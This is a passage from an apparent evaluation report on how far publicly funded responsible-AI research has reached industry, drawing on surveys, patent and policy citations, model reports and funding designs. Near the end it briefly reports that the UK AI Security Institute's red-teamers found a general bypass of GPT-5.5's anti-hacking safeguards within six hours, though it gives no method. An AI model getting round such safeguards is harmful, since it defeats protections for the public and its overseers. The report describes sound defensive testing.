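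The survey also had only 21 respondents, although Oldfield announced it to about 2,000 people, approached more than 100 directly and posted it in the chat of a conference run by Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, RAi UK's predecessor. Among those who answered, 45% said they gave priority to fairness, which is probably nine people out of 20. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. Half the respondents worked for firms with fewer than 250 employees, whereas the 2019 survey reached many more people at very large companies.

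In Oldfield's results, more people called fairness a priority, but only about 30% of respondents had measures for monitoring it during development, roughly the same share as in 2019. With 21 respondents this proves little, but it is what one would expect if what practitioners say about fairness had changed faster than what they do.

The second study has a stronger design. Vaast's *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025) reports 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 people took part both times and thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Because these are the same people, a change of sample can't explain the difference. But if each 2020 interview was with a different person, 29 of the original 55 did not return, and those who agreed to talk about ethics again may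 be the ones who had grown more interested in it. The interviewees had also become three years more senior. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and it may well have prompted more discussion of AI ethics than any guideline, publicly funded or not.

### Who answers, and what they can say

Every study here depends on volunteers describing their own work. People who care about ethics are more likely to reply to a researcher asking about it, which probably raises the reported level of awareness. Fear biases the results in the same direction. Some practitioners told Oldfield that their company might disapprove of their answering the survey, because honest answers could make it look bad. They were willing to answer some of the same questions in a second survey with a different title. Holstein and colleagues encountered the same worry in 2019, when contacts feared that their team's name would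 reach the press.

These biases have probably changed over time, so they could distort the trend in reported awareness as well as its level. In 2019 a developer could tell a researcher that fairness was not her concern without much embarrassment. By 2025 her employer was more likely to have a policy on fairness, so the same remark would have sounded like admitting a fault. Some of the reported rise could therefore come from a change in what people feel able to say.

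Complaints deserve some skepticism too. A fairness specialist who says her team is understaffed may be right, but few specialists in any field would say their team has enough staff. Practitioners can also be unreliable about causes. They are much more likely to know whether they ran a bias test last month than why their company started requiring one.

### The two commonest barriers

The two most common complaints in the review are that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work and that practitioners lack the necessary expertise. More than 120 of the 161 papers report each problem, which means at least 81 report both. The problems appear in both early and recent studies, so the new roles and procedures have not removed them.

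Low priority mostly means too little time and too few people. Those who test for bias often have to work to the product team's schedule, which leaves time only for a superficial check. Managers often resist checks that threaten to delay a launch. Some practitioners avoid the work for these reasons, and some who do it report burnout or worry that it has become a box-ticking exercise. Start-ups have an even harder time than large companies.

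The lack of expertise matters more for judging toolkits, because people can use a tool and get the wrong answer from it. Developers who use fairness packages often do not understand the difference between the measures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Hiring software recommends 40 of the qualified men, 24 of the qualified women and nobody else. It passes an equal opportunity test, which compares recommendation rates among qualified applicants, because it recommends 80% of the qualified applicants of each sex. It does badly on a disparate impact test, which compares rates among all applicants, because it recommends 40% of the men and only 24% of the women. Whether the software is fair depends on why fewer of the women count as qualified, and a package cannot determine that. A developer who doesn't know the difference between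 the tests may report whichever result looks better.

In a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every measure in a fairness toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that a model was fair. In an earlier study led by Deng, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the data on sex, although other data often carry the same information. A survey that asked only whether people use a fairness toolkit would have counted all these participants as successes.

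According to more than 100 of the 161 papers in the review, the available tools and guidelines are too general for everyday work. For a 2024 paper, Jacques Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that their organisations also struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, because the guidelines don't match the stages of building a system. In 19 of the reviewed papers, researchers proposed tools for a particular use, industry or stage of work, often designing them with practitioners. Generative AI has added new difficulties, since developers struggle to define a fair output when a system can produce almost anything. Few of the reviewed papers deal specifically with generative AI, so the review is less informative about the systems that many companies now build.

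### What practitioners say moved them

Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in continental Europe often trace their awareness of AI ethics to EU rules, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Many in the United States and Britain first learned about AI ethics through company policy and public debate. For Australia, the reviewers cite the government's AI ethics principles as an influence.

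The evidence for data protection law is the most convincing because it appears in several kinds of study. All four papers that asked practitioners to rank the concerns of responsible AI put privacy first. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six more. Of those surveyed, 91% thought it very important to design AI ethically. When asked which principles their company claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security, while only 7% named autonomy or solidarity. Morley and colleagues' explanation is that companies must pay for data protection but can refuse to pay for principles that no law enforces.

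However, a law mainly draws attention to its own subject. The early studies found that practitioners knew about privacy because of the GDPR and California's equivalent, but saw it as an issue for software in general rather than for AI. A law can also lead companies to set requirements without providing the means to meet them. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where discrimination law already applies, companies often formally required fairness tests but seldom provided the staff or expertise to run them.

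Practitioners also use the prospect of regulation to win money and staff from their managers, and companies have written policies and created jobs in anticipation of the AI Act. The review covers studies only up to August 2025, so it can't show whether companies reduced this work after the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026. A fall in spending since then would be good evidence that companies had been doing the work because of the law rather than out of conviction.

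Among Oldfield's respondents who gave their motives, about 68% wanted to avoid breaking the law, 60% cited a sense of ethical responsibility, and 58% wanted to avoid a public relations disaster. Oldfield concludes that the growth of regulation has left practitioners with "indecision and overwhelm", and repeats the point in a blog post, *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (2023), attributing the problem to the number of sources of guidance. But only two people in the survey of practitioners answered the question about what might limit their use of AI, and one of them wrote only "Regulation". The complaint is still plausible, because Morley and colleagues' interviewees said that the number of ethical frameworks caused confusion.

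Company policy is the influence best supported by a single figure. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that asked 100 practitioners how they had come to know about AI ethics and let them choose several reasons. Sixty-three chose workplace rules and policies, 54 the news and other media, 49 personal interest and 17 customer complaints. These counts are inferred from the published percentages, which are shares of all the reasons chosen and fit a total of 272. Most respondents were junior, with 71 having worked on AI for two years or less, and 83 were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

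The claim about Australia is much weaker, because two of the studies that Deng and colleagues cite do not support it. Pant and colleagues work mostly at an Australian university, but only nine of their respondents lived in Oceania. They used the government's list of principles in some of their questions, but did not ask whether anyone had learned about ethics from that list.

The other study, *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), is based on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Because CSIRO is a public body, the study is weak evidence about practice in industry. The interviewers gave each person a summary of the government's principles beforehand, then asked which ones had come up in their work. Reliability came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, privacy in 17 and human-centred values in only three.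 These answers show which principles already matched what the interviewees did, but not whether the government's document had taught them anything.

### How much of this rests on funded projects

None of the three influences is a research project. Legislators wrote the GDPR, managers wrote the company policies, and the Australian principles came from the government. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a paper on how people can challenge the decisions of algorithms, reprints the questions that the industry department asked the public about a draft of the principles, including whether they reflected Australians' values. As with the EU's expert group, influence came through an official process that a government had set up.

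Publicly funded work could still influence company policy without practitioners knowing. For example, a developer at a recruitment firm might truthfully tell a researcher that she tests her model for bias because company policy requires it. But the compliance officer who wrote the policy may have taken its headings from the EU expert group's guidelines, or its test from a university's free guide. Because the developer doesn't know this, her survey answer would count only as evidence of company policy's influence.

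The surveys were not designed to detect whether publicly funded projects influence company policies. Pant and colleagues gave respondents six possible reasons for their awareness of AI ethics, none of which was a law, a government guideline or a research project. Respondents could add their own reason, but only two did, and both named their university. Many countries fund universities publicly, but that funding is separate from grants for ethics toolkits. An evaluator would learn more by asking compliance officers which documents they used to write their company's policy.

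The best candidate for direct public influence in the review is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Deng and colleagues write that practitioners are increasingly building it into their companies' procedures. They cite two papers, one mainly about conflicts of values between large technology companies and their employees, and the other mainly about designers and transparency standards. Neither is a good basis for estimating how many companies use the framework, and the review gives no estimate. The claim is probably true, given the legal advantage that NIST's guidance carries in Texas, but it doesn't help much in judging the value of research grants, because the framework did not come from a funded project.

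The study by Morley and colleagues has a more modest link to public funding. Three of the six researchers worked at Digital Catapult, the government-backed innovation centre, and they found the start-ups they interviewed through one of its programmes. Public money therefore helped pay for research into what practitioners want. Of the 54 survey respondents, 13% had used ethical design specifications, which are concrete requirements for a product, and 28% said they would find them useful. By comparison, 20% had a code of conduct and 24% wanted one. On these figures, a funder would do better to pay for specifications than for another code, though people often say they would use a tool and then don't find the time.

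### Widely used tools and unused toolkits

The review's account of growing use seems to contradict RAi UK's conclusion that few toolkits have many users. Other reviewers are also pessimistic. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) states that guidelines for responsible AI "currently fail to impact practice", partly because they are abstract and partly because nobody inside the company is accountable for following them. *The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025) notes that researchers have produced many toolkits and frameworks, yet turning principles into practice remains difficult. Deng and colleagues, however, cite this paper as evidence that practitioners are adopting toolkits.

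Most of the contradiction arises because the two groups counted different things. Deng and colleagues asked whether people used any tool, while RAi UK asked whether each tool had users. Both accounts could be correct. Suppose 60 of every 100 practitioners use a fairness package, and all of them choose from the same five. Responsible AI tools would then be in common use. But if those five were the only popular entries in the OECD's catalogue of more than 900 tools, over 99% of the catalogue would have few users or none.

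The packages that Deng and colleagues name as gaining users come mostly from Microsoft, IBM and Google. Some of the written guidance does too, such as Google's People + AI Guidebook, which helps designers plan AI products. The studies of low uptake cover many more tools from universities and public bodies. Large companies can maintain a package for years, fit it to software that developers already use and promote it to customers, which few funded projects can do once their grant ends. The Manchester team also looked only for adoption by small firms.

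SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining why a model reached a particular result, are exceptions to this division. Both came out of university research, and practitioners now adapt them to suit their own customers. An engineer who installs SHAP has no reason to know whether public grants paid for that research, so that would need to be checked in funding records. Both methods are software that solves a narrow technical problem, which developers had for commercial as well as ethical reasons. A bank that can't explain its own loan model will have trouble with its managers and its regulator, even if no one raises ethical concerns. Publicly funded checklists mostly don't give developers a commercial reason to use them.

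A popular tool can also leave organisational obstacles in place. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, concludes from a separate review that the barriers lie in how organisations work, while most available remedies are narrow and technical.

This disagreement could be narrowed with little work. Deng and colleagues plan to publish a database of the 161 papers they studied. Someone could go through the papers, list every tool and guideline that a participant named without prompting, and look up who made each one. The list would be biased towards American companies and would miss whatever public bodies use. But if a toolkit from an EU or British project never came up in conversations with several thousand practitioners, its funder could reasonably conclude that it had not reached industry.

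## Traces in patents, company reports and widely used tools

Interviews depend on what practitioners remember and are willing to say. Researchers can avoid this problem by searching patents, company reports and the footnotes of policy papers, which people write for other purposes. These records also have gaps, and most searches so far have covered responsible AI research in general, without separating out the publicly funded part.

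### Patents that cite responsible AI research

When a company applies for a US patent, it must list the earlier work it knows to be relevant, and the examiner can add more. A citation to a research paper therefore shows that someone involved in the application thought it relevant, but not that the company used the paper or ever sold the invention.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations. It found that most AI firms did little or no responsible AI research, and that leading firms published much less of it than conventional AI research. Industry patents seldom built on the responsible AI literature.

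The patent finding is weaker than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues report how many responsible AI papers patents cited, but not the share of the field's papers that patents cited. Because the field is small, patents would cite fewer of its papers even if they drew on every field equally. The AI patent data also end in 2018, before most of the field's literature existed. FAccT, one of its two main conferences, was first held that year. A revision in January 2026 did not extend the data.

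*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), by Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs, measures the share of responsible AI papers cited in American patents. The researchers collected about 175,000 computing papers from 2015 to 2022 and used a language model to compare each abstract with 25 keywords, many of them from NIST's risk framework. They kept the closest 1%, or 1,747 papers, and matched their titles and authors against the patents' references.

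| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 4.8% | 47.4% |
| Privacy | 538 | 7.4% | 52.6% |
| Accountability | 318 | 2.8% | 41.5% |
| Explainability | 219 | 5.5% | 55.3% |
| Sustainability | 115 | 7.8% | 52.2% |

Patents cited 97 of the papers, or 5.6%. These were mostly famous papers. For example, the 40 privacy papers cited in patents had received almost half of all academic citations to the privacy papers. An ordinary project report is much less likely to be cited in a patent. The papers are also loosely classified by topic. One of the sustainability papers is "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", which is mainly about the cost of maintaining software.

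The code column is weak evidence of uptake. The sample included tens of thousands of papers chosen because their code was public, which inflates the share, and the typical paper had one repository, which may well be the paper's own. Septiandri and colleagues conclude that responsible AI research reaches patents or code less often than other AI research, citing figures of 16.9% for computer vision and 18.7% for language processing. But by their own counts, about 51% of responsible AI papers reached patents or code. The conclusion may hold for patents alone, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

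By one estimate, a responsible AI paper takes more than eight years on average to reach a patent. Nobody could have observed a wait that long in papers from 2015 onwards, so the estimate probably means only that fewer than half would reach a patent within the period covered. Even so, a patent search today would miss most of what research from the early 2020s will eventually contribute.

Patent data, like the EU auditors' patent count, will reveal little about the effect of guidelines, because a company that follows one usually has nothing to patent. Patents are more useful for tracing new privacy or explanation techniques. Companies also change how much they patent for unrelated reasons. IBM, for example, stopped trying to lead the world in patents around 2020.

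### Citations in policy documents

Policy documents seem a better place to look for guidance. Researchers mostly use the Overton database to search them. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) reports that policy documents had cited 3.9% of all papers from 2010 to 2019. The 4.8% reported for Britain's engineering research council is therefore close to the overall rate.

The share of policy documents that cite research depends heavily on who writes them. According to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), 4.7% of government documents in Overton cite any scholarly work, compared with 20.9% of those from intergovernmental bodies and 31.0% of those from think tanks. A ministry can adopt a project's recommendation without citing it, while a think tank with no power over the rule cites the project three times. A citation count would then include the think tank's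 document and miss the ministry's.

Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study AI policy documents, whose number has grown substantially since 2018. They found that these documents mostly cite high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and that the United States stands out in both producing and funding the research. They looked at the research behind AI policy as a whole, so their results don't show how often policy documents cite ethics research, but the results do suggest that a toolkit manual or project report has little chance of being cited.

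Intergovernmental organisations are also more likely to cite a paper if they have often cited one of its authors before. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) linked 230,737 papers cited by these organisations to their authors. The organisations had directly cited 0.71% of papers published since 2015, but the chance was above 10% for papers with an author who already had eight or more papers cited in this way.

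Asatani and colleagues tested whether subject alone explained this by pairing climate papers by the most influential scientists with papers by others on nearly the same topic. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. More than 40% of the top 100 climate scientists had also written for the UN's climate panel. Personal contact with officials would explain the gap and fits the histories of the HLEG and SIENNA, but well-connected scientists may also write better papers. Influence is less concentrated in data science and AI, where 3.5% of the cited authors account for 30% of the cited work, than in climate modelling, where 0.62% do. A newcomer may therefore have a better chance of influence in AI.

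Indirect citations are not much help in telling useful projects from useless ones, because nearly every paper has them. Asatani and colleagues found that 93.3% of papers connect to an intergovernmental document through some chain of references.

Overton's coverage is another problem. Szomszor and Adie (2022) compared the database with the outcomes that British researchers had reported to their funders. They concluded that it holds enough linked documents for analysis in some fields, naming health, economics, social care and the environment, but not computing. For AI ethics, a citation in Overton is worth following up, but a low count is weak evidence that a project failed.

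### What companies publish about their principles

Companies also publish AI principles and strategies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) uses data on companies worldwide and finds that few publicly commit to an AI governance framework. Many publish an AI strategy, but it is less clear how they carry it out. Even a public commitment would show only awareness, or at best uptake.

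Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, offer an explanation for the commitments that do exist. They collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms by hand and linked them to job advertisements, publications and patents. They argue that AI scientists favour responsible practices and that firms adopt principles to attract them. If so, universities may influence companies through the people they train, many of them with public money, and this influence would not appear in citations. But a firm can easily publish principles to please recruits without changing a product.

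A study announced by the University of Westminster (2026) compared 2,452 transcripts of earnings calls by large American companies with patent data from 2011 to 2021. Firms whose leaders emphasised responsible AI produced more patents. This is a correlation, which could plausibly arise because firms doing more AI work both talk more about its risks and patent more. The study also does not show where the leaders got their ideas.

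### What developers report about their own models

The documents that developers publish with a new AI model are more specific because they can contain test results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined these documents for 186 models. They also examined 248 sources published after the models' release, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders, and interviewed ten people who work for model developers.

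Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the test.

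Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose the sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so nearly all of those studies included one, whereas they counted a developer's report even if it didn't cover the subject. The gap shows that outsiders explain their tests much better, but it doesn't measure how many models they test. Outsiders concentrate on popular American models, followed by Chinese ones.

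The trend over time is more informative because it compares the same kind of document throughout. The yearly figures below are averages of the published quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
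| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to autumn) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies, so new developers that report less don't fully explain the lower average. Meta reported on bias in detail for three early models but only vaguely for its latest. They describe similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The bias score recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out in that quarter. Their search ended in October 2025, so it excludes later models.

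The decline in environmental reporting matters most for judging ethics research. Developers knew how to report energy use and emissions in 2022 but then largely stopped, so a grant for a better way to measure emissions would not solve the problem. One interviewee said the environment had become a "touchy subject" and companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

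Research could help more with privacy and labour conditions, where Reuel and colleagues attribute some of the missing reporting to a lack of reliable methods. Only 8% of the release reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. But outsiders can't provide this information on their own, since only the developer knows how many workers it used and what it paid them.

Public money does not guarantee good reporting either. Models from government organisations averaged 0.36 at release, below industry (0.56) and academia (0.77). BigScience, an open collaboration that trained its main model on a French public supercomputer, scored 0.86, above OpenAI and Anthropic but below Google and Meta.

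Like patents, these documents understate what happens in private. One interviewee said that some leading companies test sensitive content intensively, and little of that work needs to appear in a report. Reuel and colleagues also left out joint tests with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because those mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. The scores therefore measure what developers disclose about social impact, not how much ethics research they have read. Still, a developer that had adopted the field's methods and was proud of the results could easily have reported them.

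### Who paid for the methods practitioners use

Tracing popular tools back to their funding avoids the problem of missing citations. The table covers six tools that practitioners report using. The research papers behind these tools usually list the grants that funded the work. When they don't, the authors' employers are the best guide to who funded it.

| Tool | What it does | Made at | Main funder |
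|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (2016) | Explains one result by fitting a simple model to similar cases | University of Washington | US military research agencies, with chip industry money |
| SHAP (2017) | Divides a result among the inputs that produced it | University of Washington | US science and health agencies, and a cancer charity |
| Datasheets for datasets (2018) | Lists questions for the makers of a dataset | Mostly Microsoft | Mostly Microsoft |
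| Model cards (2019) | Summarises a model's purpose and performance | Mostly Google | Google |
| Fairlearn | Measures and reduces unfairness | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| AIF360 (2018) | Measures and reduces unfairness | IBM | IBM |

Public money paid for much of the work on the two explanation methods, but it did not come from AI ethics programmes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, acknowledged the US Office of Naval Research and a research centre sponsored by the semiconductor industry and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, acknowledged the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society. Two of the science foundation's grants came from its biology division. Banks and recruiters now use SHAP, which was developed partly with a grant to help biologists understand why a model made a prediction.

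The line between public and private work is less clear than the table suggests. AIF360 is IBM's software, but it includes published algorithms, several of them by university researchers who may have had public grants. Developers who use it may therefore be using publicly funded research. Confirming this would mean checking the acknowledgements in the paper behind each algorithm.

A method like SHAP spreads easily because any developer can run it on almost any model without consulting a manager, whereas applying a guideline on whether the model should exist requires a meeting and somebody with authority. SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose a hiring model gives a typical applicant a 30% chance of an interview. One applicant's experience alone would raise that to 50%, her test score alone would raise it to 40%, and the two together raise it to 80%. Experience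 adds 20 points if counted first and 40 if counted second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 30. The test score gets the other 20.

Guidance can still spread. Model cards and datasheets are forms of guidance, and Septiandri and colleagues note that drafts of the AI Act referred to both. The final Act encourages makers of open-source AI components to use them. Model cards have become nearly standard, while Reuel and colleagues say other templates have had limited uptake, probably because companies fear revealing that they trained on data unlawfully. But developers can fill in a model card and still leave out embarrassing information, and the low scores for their documents show that the spread of model cards has not produced full reporting.

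Among publicly funded work, technical methods seem to have spread further in industry than guidance, while guidance has done better where officials promoted or required it, as with FRAIA in the Netherlands. The evidence that technical methods spread further is thin because it comes from methods that were widely adopted, and nobody lists the publicly funded explanation methods that developers ignored. Septiandri and colleagues' sample alone contains 219 papers on explainability, very few of which can have become as popular as LIME or SHAP.

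Suppose public funders paid for 1,000 technical methods and 50 guides, and two of the methods became widely used but none of the guides did. This would not show that methods are the better investment, because only 0.2% of them succeeded, and if guides had the same success rate, there would still be a 90% chance that none of the 50 did. To compare the two fairly, an evaluator would have to start from the funders' lists of grants, sort the projects into methods and guidance, and then look for users of each one, including the obscure ones.

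## Funding designs for safety-relevant research

How a government distributes research money affects which projects can find users. Most of the funding designs compared here support safety-relevant research, meaning research that could lower the risk of serious harm from AI systems, for example through better testing, alignment (making AI act as people intend) or human oversight. The oldest design dealt with genetics, but it is an obvious model for AI.

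| Design | Example | Who chooses the problem | Who receives the money | Access to models and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of a science programme | Ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, US, from 1990 | Researchers, within the programme's themes | Mostly universities | Not relevant to genetics |
| Open academic call | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US, from 2023 | Researchers, within a broad call | Mostly universities | No special access |
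| Joint funding with a company | Fairness in AI, US, from 2019 | Researchers, within the funders' call | Mostly universities | No special access |
| Hub with follow-on grants | Responsible AI UK | Researchers and their partners | Universities | Whatever partners supply |
| Mission agency | ARIA's Safeguarded AI, Britain, from 2024 | A programme director | Universities, companies, non-profits, individuals | Software tools that the programme builds |
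| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute, from 2023 | Staff for tests, researchers for grants | Its own staff and outside researchers | Unreleased models for staff, computing for some grant holders |
| Conditions on all AI grants | Proposal by Gardner and colleagues | Applicants, under the funder's conditions | Anyone who wins an AI grant | None |

### A fixed share of a science budget

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, set aside about 3% of their genome budgets for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The NIH later raised its share to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. Scholars proposed their own projects on topics such as genetic privacy, consent to research and the use of genetic tests in medicine.

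Funding for ethics therefore grew with funding for the science, and ethicists did not have to compete with geneticists for it. By comparison, Horizon 2020's budget line for science and society received 0.6% of the programme's budget.

The programme produced a large literature, but its effect on policy is harder to establish. In 1992 a House of Representatives committee complained that the programme had no adequate way of turning research into policy. In 1996 a committee that the two funders had asked to evaluate the programme recommended separate bodies to oversee the research and to advise on policy.

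The best evidence of an effect on law is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American health insurers and employers use genetic information. The programme's working group and a national breast cancer initiative recommended limits on insurers in 1995, and Congress passed some limits the next year. But patients' groups also campaigned for the Act, and many states already had similar laws. The research probably contributed to the Act over those 13 years.

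Because the genome project funded its own critics, they might have gone easy on it. The legal minimum for this funding partly reduced that risk, since managers could not punish criticism by cutting the total, though they still chose which studies to fund. The House committee's complaint matters more for AI, because a fixed share guarantees that somebody will do the research but gives regulators no reason to read it.

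### Open calls and company money

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a call named Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The funders planned to spend about $20 million and awarded $10.9 million in the first year. Applicants had to define safe behaviour for their system and produce mathematical or experimental evidence that the system met that definition. For a delivery drone, that might mean showing that it stays a set distance from people even in winds it was not trained on.

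An open call suits problems that no company or official has noticed yet, because researchers propose the ideas. The results are mostly papers and code. Three-year grants from the first round would have ended around autumn 2026, so it is too early to count uptake fairly.

A fair criticism of open calls is that academics end up working on small systems, because the grants don't give them access to companies' unreleased models. A method that works on a drone may fail on a large language model. But general methods sometimes come from unlikely places, as SHAP did from work that the NSF's biology division helped to fund.

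In 2019 the NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, and the programme funded more than 30 projects. The NSF chose the winners through its usual peer review, without Amazon.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected in *Nature* that year that the NSF was lending Amazon its legitimacy and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry. The NSF's control over selection is a good reply to the suspicion that Amazon could pick its favourites, but it does not address concerns about the choice of subject. A call for work on making AI fair will mostly attract people who think that is possible. In 2019 Amazon was selling face recognition to American police forces, and some researchers thought it should stop. Researchers could test for bias by counting how many of these projects, and how many NSF fairness projects without a sponsor,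 examined a large company's product.

### Follow-on grants with partners

Responsible AI UK gives some of its funding to researchers who apply with named partners to put an existing research result to use. Its listed projects include a police accountability tool that a Sheffield Hallam team is developing with the Metropolitan Police and Humberside Police. A Swansea team is working with community groups and NGOs to refine a speech recognition toolkit for languages with few recordings. The University of Birmingham's project on European standards works with Britain's equality regulator and a European network of equality bodies.

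This design involves a potential user from the start, and RAi UK can show a fair amount of uptake, though no clear case of a changed rule. The design's weakness is that the easiest partners to recruit are those who already agree with the researchers. The project on generative AI for small firms builds on SHERPA and SIENNA, and its partner, Trilateral Research, worked on both. The company knows the material well, but its use of the new guidance would be little evidence of whether an ordinary small firm wants it.

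Police forces and regulators are better partners in this respect because they can change what other people do. A funder could strengthen the design by holding back part of the grant until an organisation outside the original team has used the result and recorded what it changed.

### A director who can stop

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that is likely to fail but valuable if it works. It gives each programme to a director, who designs it, picks the teams and can end projects early. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) reports 15 programmes. Universities received 38% of that year's research funding, non-profits 29%, companies 21% and public bodies most of the rest.

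Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. The original plan was to build AI with a mathematical guarantee. For software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on how far the software may raise the risk of a blackout. An AI system would then propose a controller for the grid, with a certificate proving that it meets the specification. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but a small program can check one quickly and reject any controller that lacks a valid proof. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this kind.

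In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million funding call, nearly a third of the programme's budget, shortly before applications closed. The winner would have developed the machine learning that the plan required. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. When he told two colleagues that he was likely to choose nobody, one of them, the chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop the call at once, and the chief executive agreed.

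ARIA moved the money to its toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical equipment but let the first-round teams finish. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, that the change was also made because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme will now start by applying its tools to cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

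So far the programme has produced mathematical theory, parts of the toolkit and studies of possible uses. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how those chains operate. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the theory projects as closed. ARIA's accounts of the programme do not yet name a system in everyday use that the tools have made safer.

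This design depends heavily on one person's judgement. Anyone who had written a proposal for the cancelled call lost that work. ARIA can reply that it would otherwise have spent £18 million on something companies were about to provide. This is convincing, and few funders ask what would happen without their grant and act on the answer. ARIA is also under less pressure to spend for its own sake. It used £152.3 million of a permitted £184 million in 2025–26, and says it does not try to spend up to the limit.

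The reply is less convincing about the programme's purpose. The programme originally aimed, among other things, to restrict how companies release powerful AI, but it now aims mainly to help people verify software and strengthen society's defences. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models with the open-source toolkit, which could make those models better at both programming and proofs.

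A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification for loan software does not mention discrimination by sex, a proof will not reveal it. Ammann says that as proofs become more common, people will have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme therefore includes work on how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

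### A government institute that tests models

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, publishes testing software and gives grants. DSIT, its parent ministry, has budgeted £240 million for it, or about £60 million a year if the budget covers the four years to 2029–30.

AISI's staff get access that no university grant provides. OpenAI has given them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also let them switch off some protections to examine others.

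AISI's tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 show what this access can achieve. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the testers took six hours to find a general way around the model's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. OpenAI's safety document for the model, *GPT-5.5*, has a section on the tests.

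The order of events suggests that OpenAI made those updates because of AISI's tests, which would be impact in the strict sense. OpenAI also used other outside testers, who might have found the same weakness later. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, the product changed within weeks of the tests, and the steps are easier to trace than those of any ethics toolkit.

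AISI released Inspect, a framework for testing language models, in April 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it.

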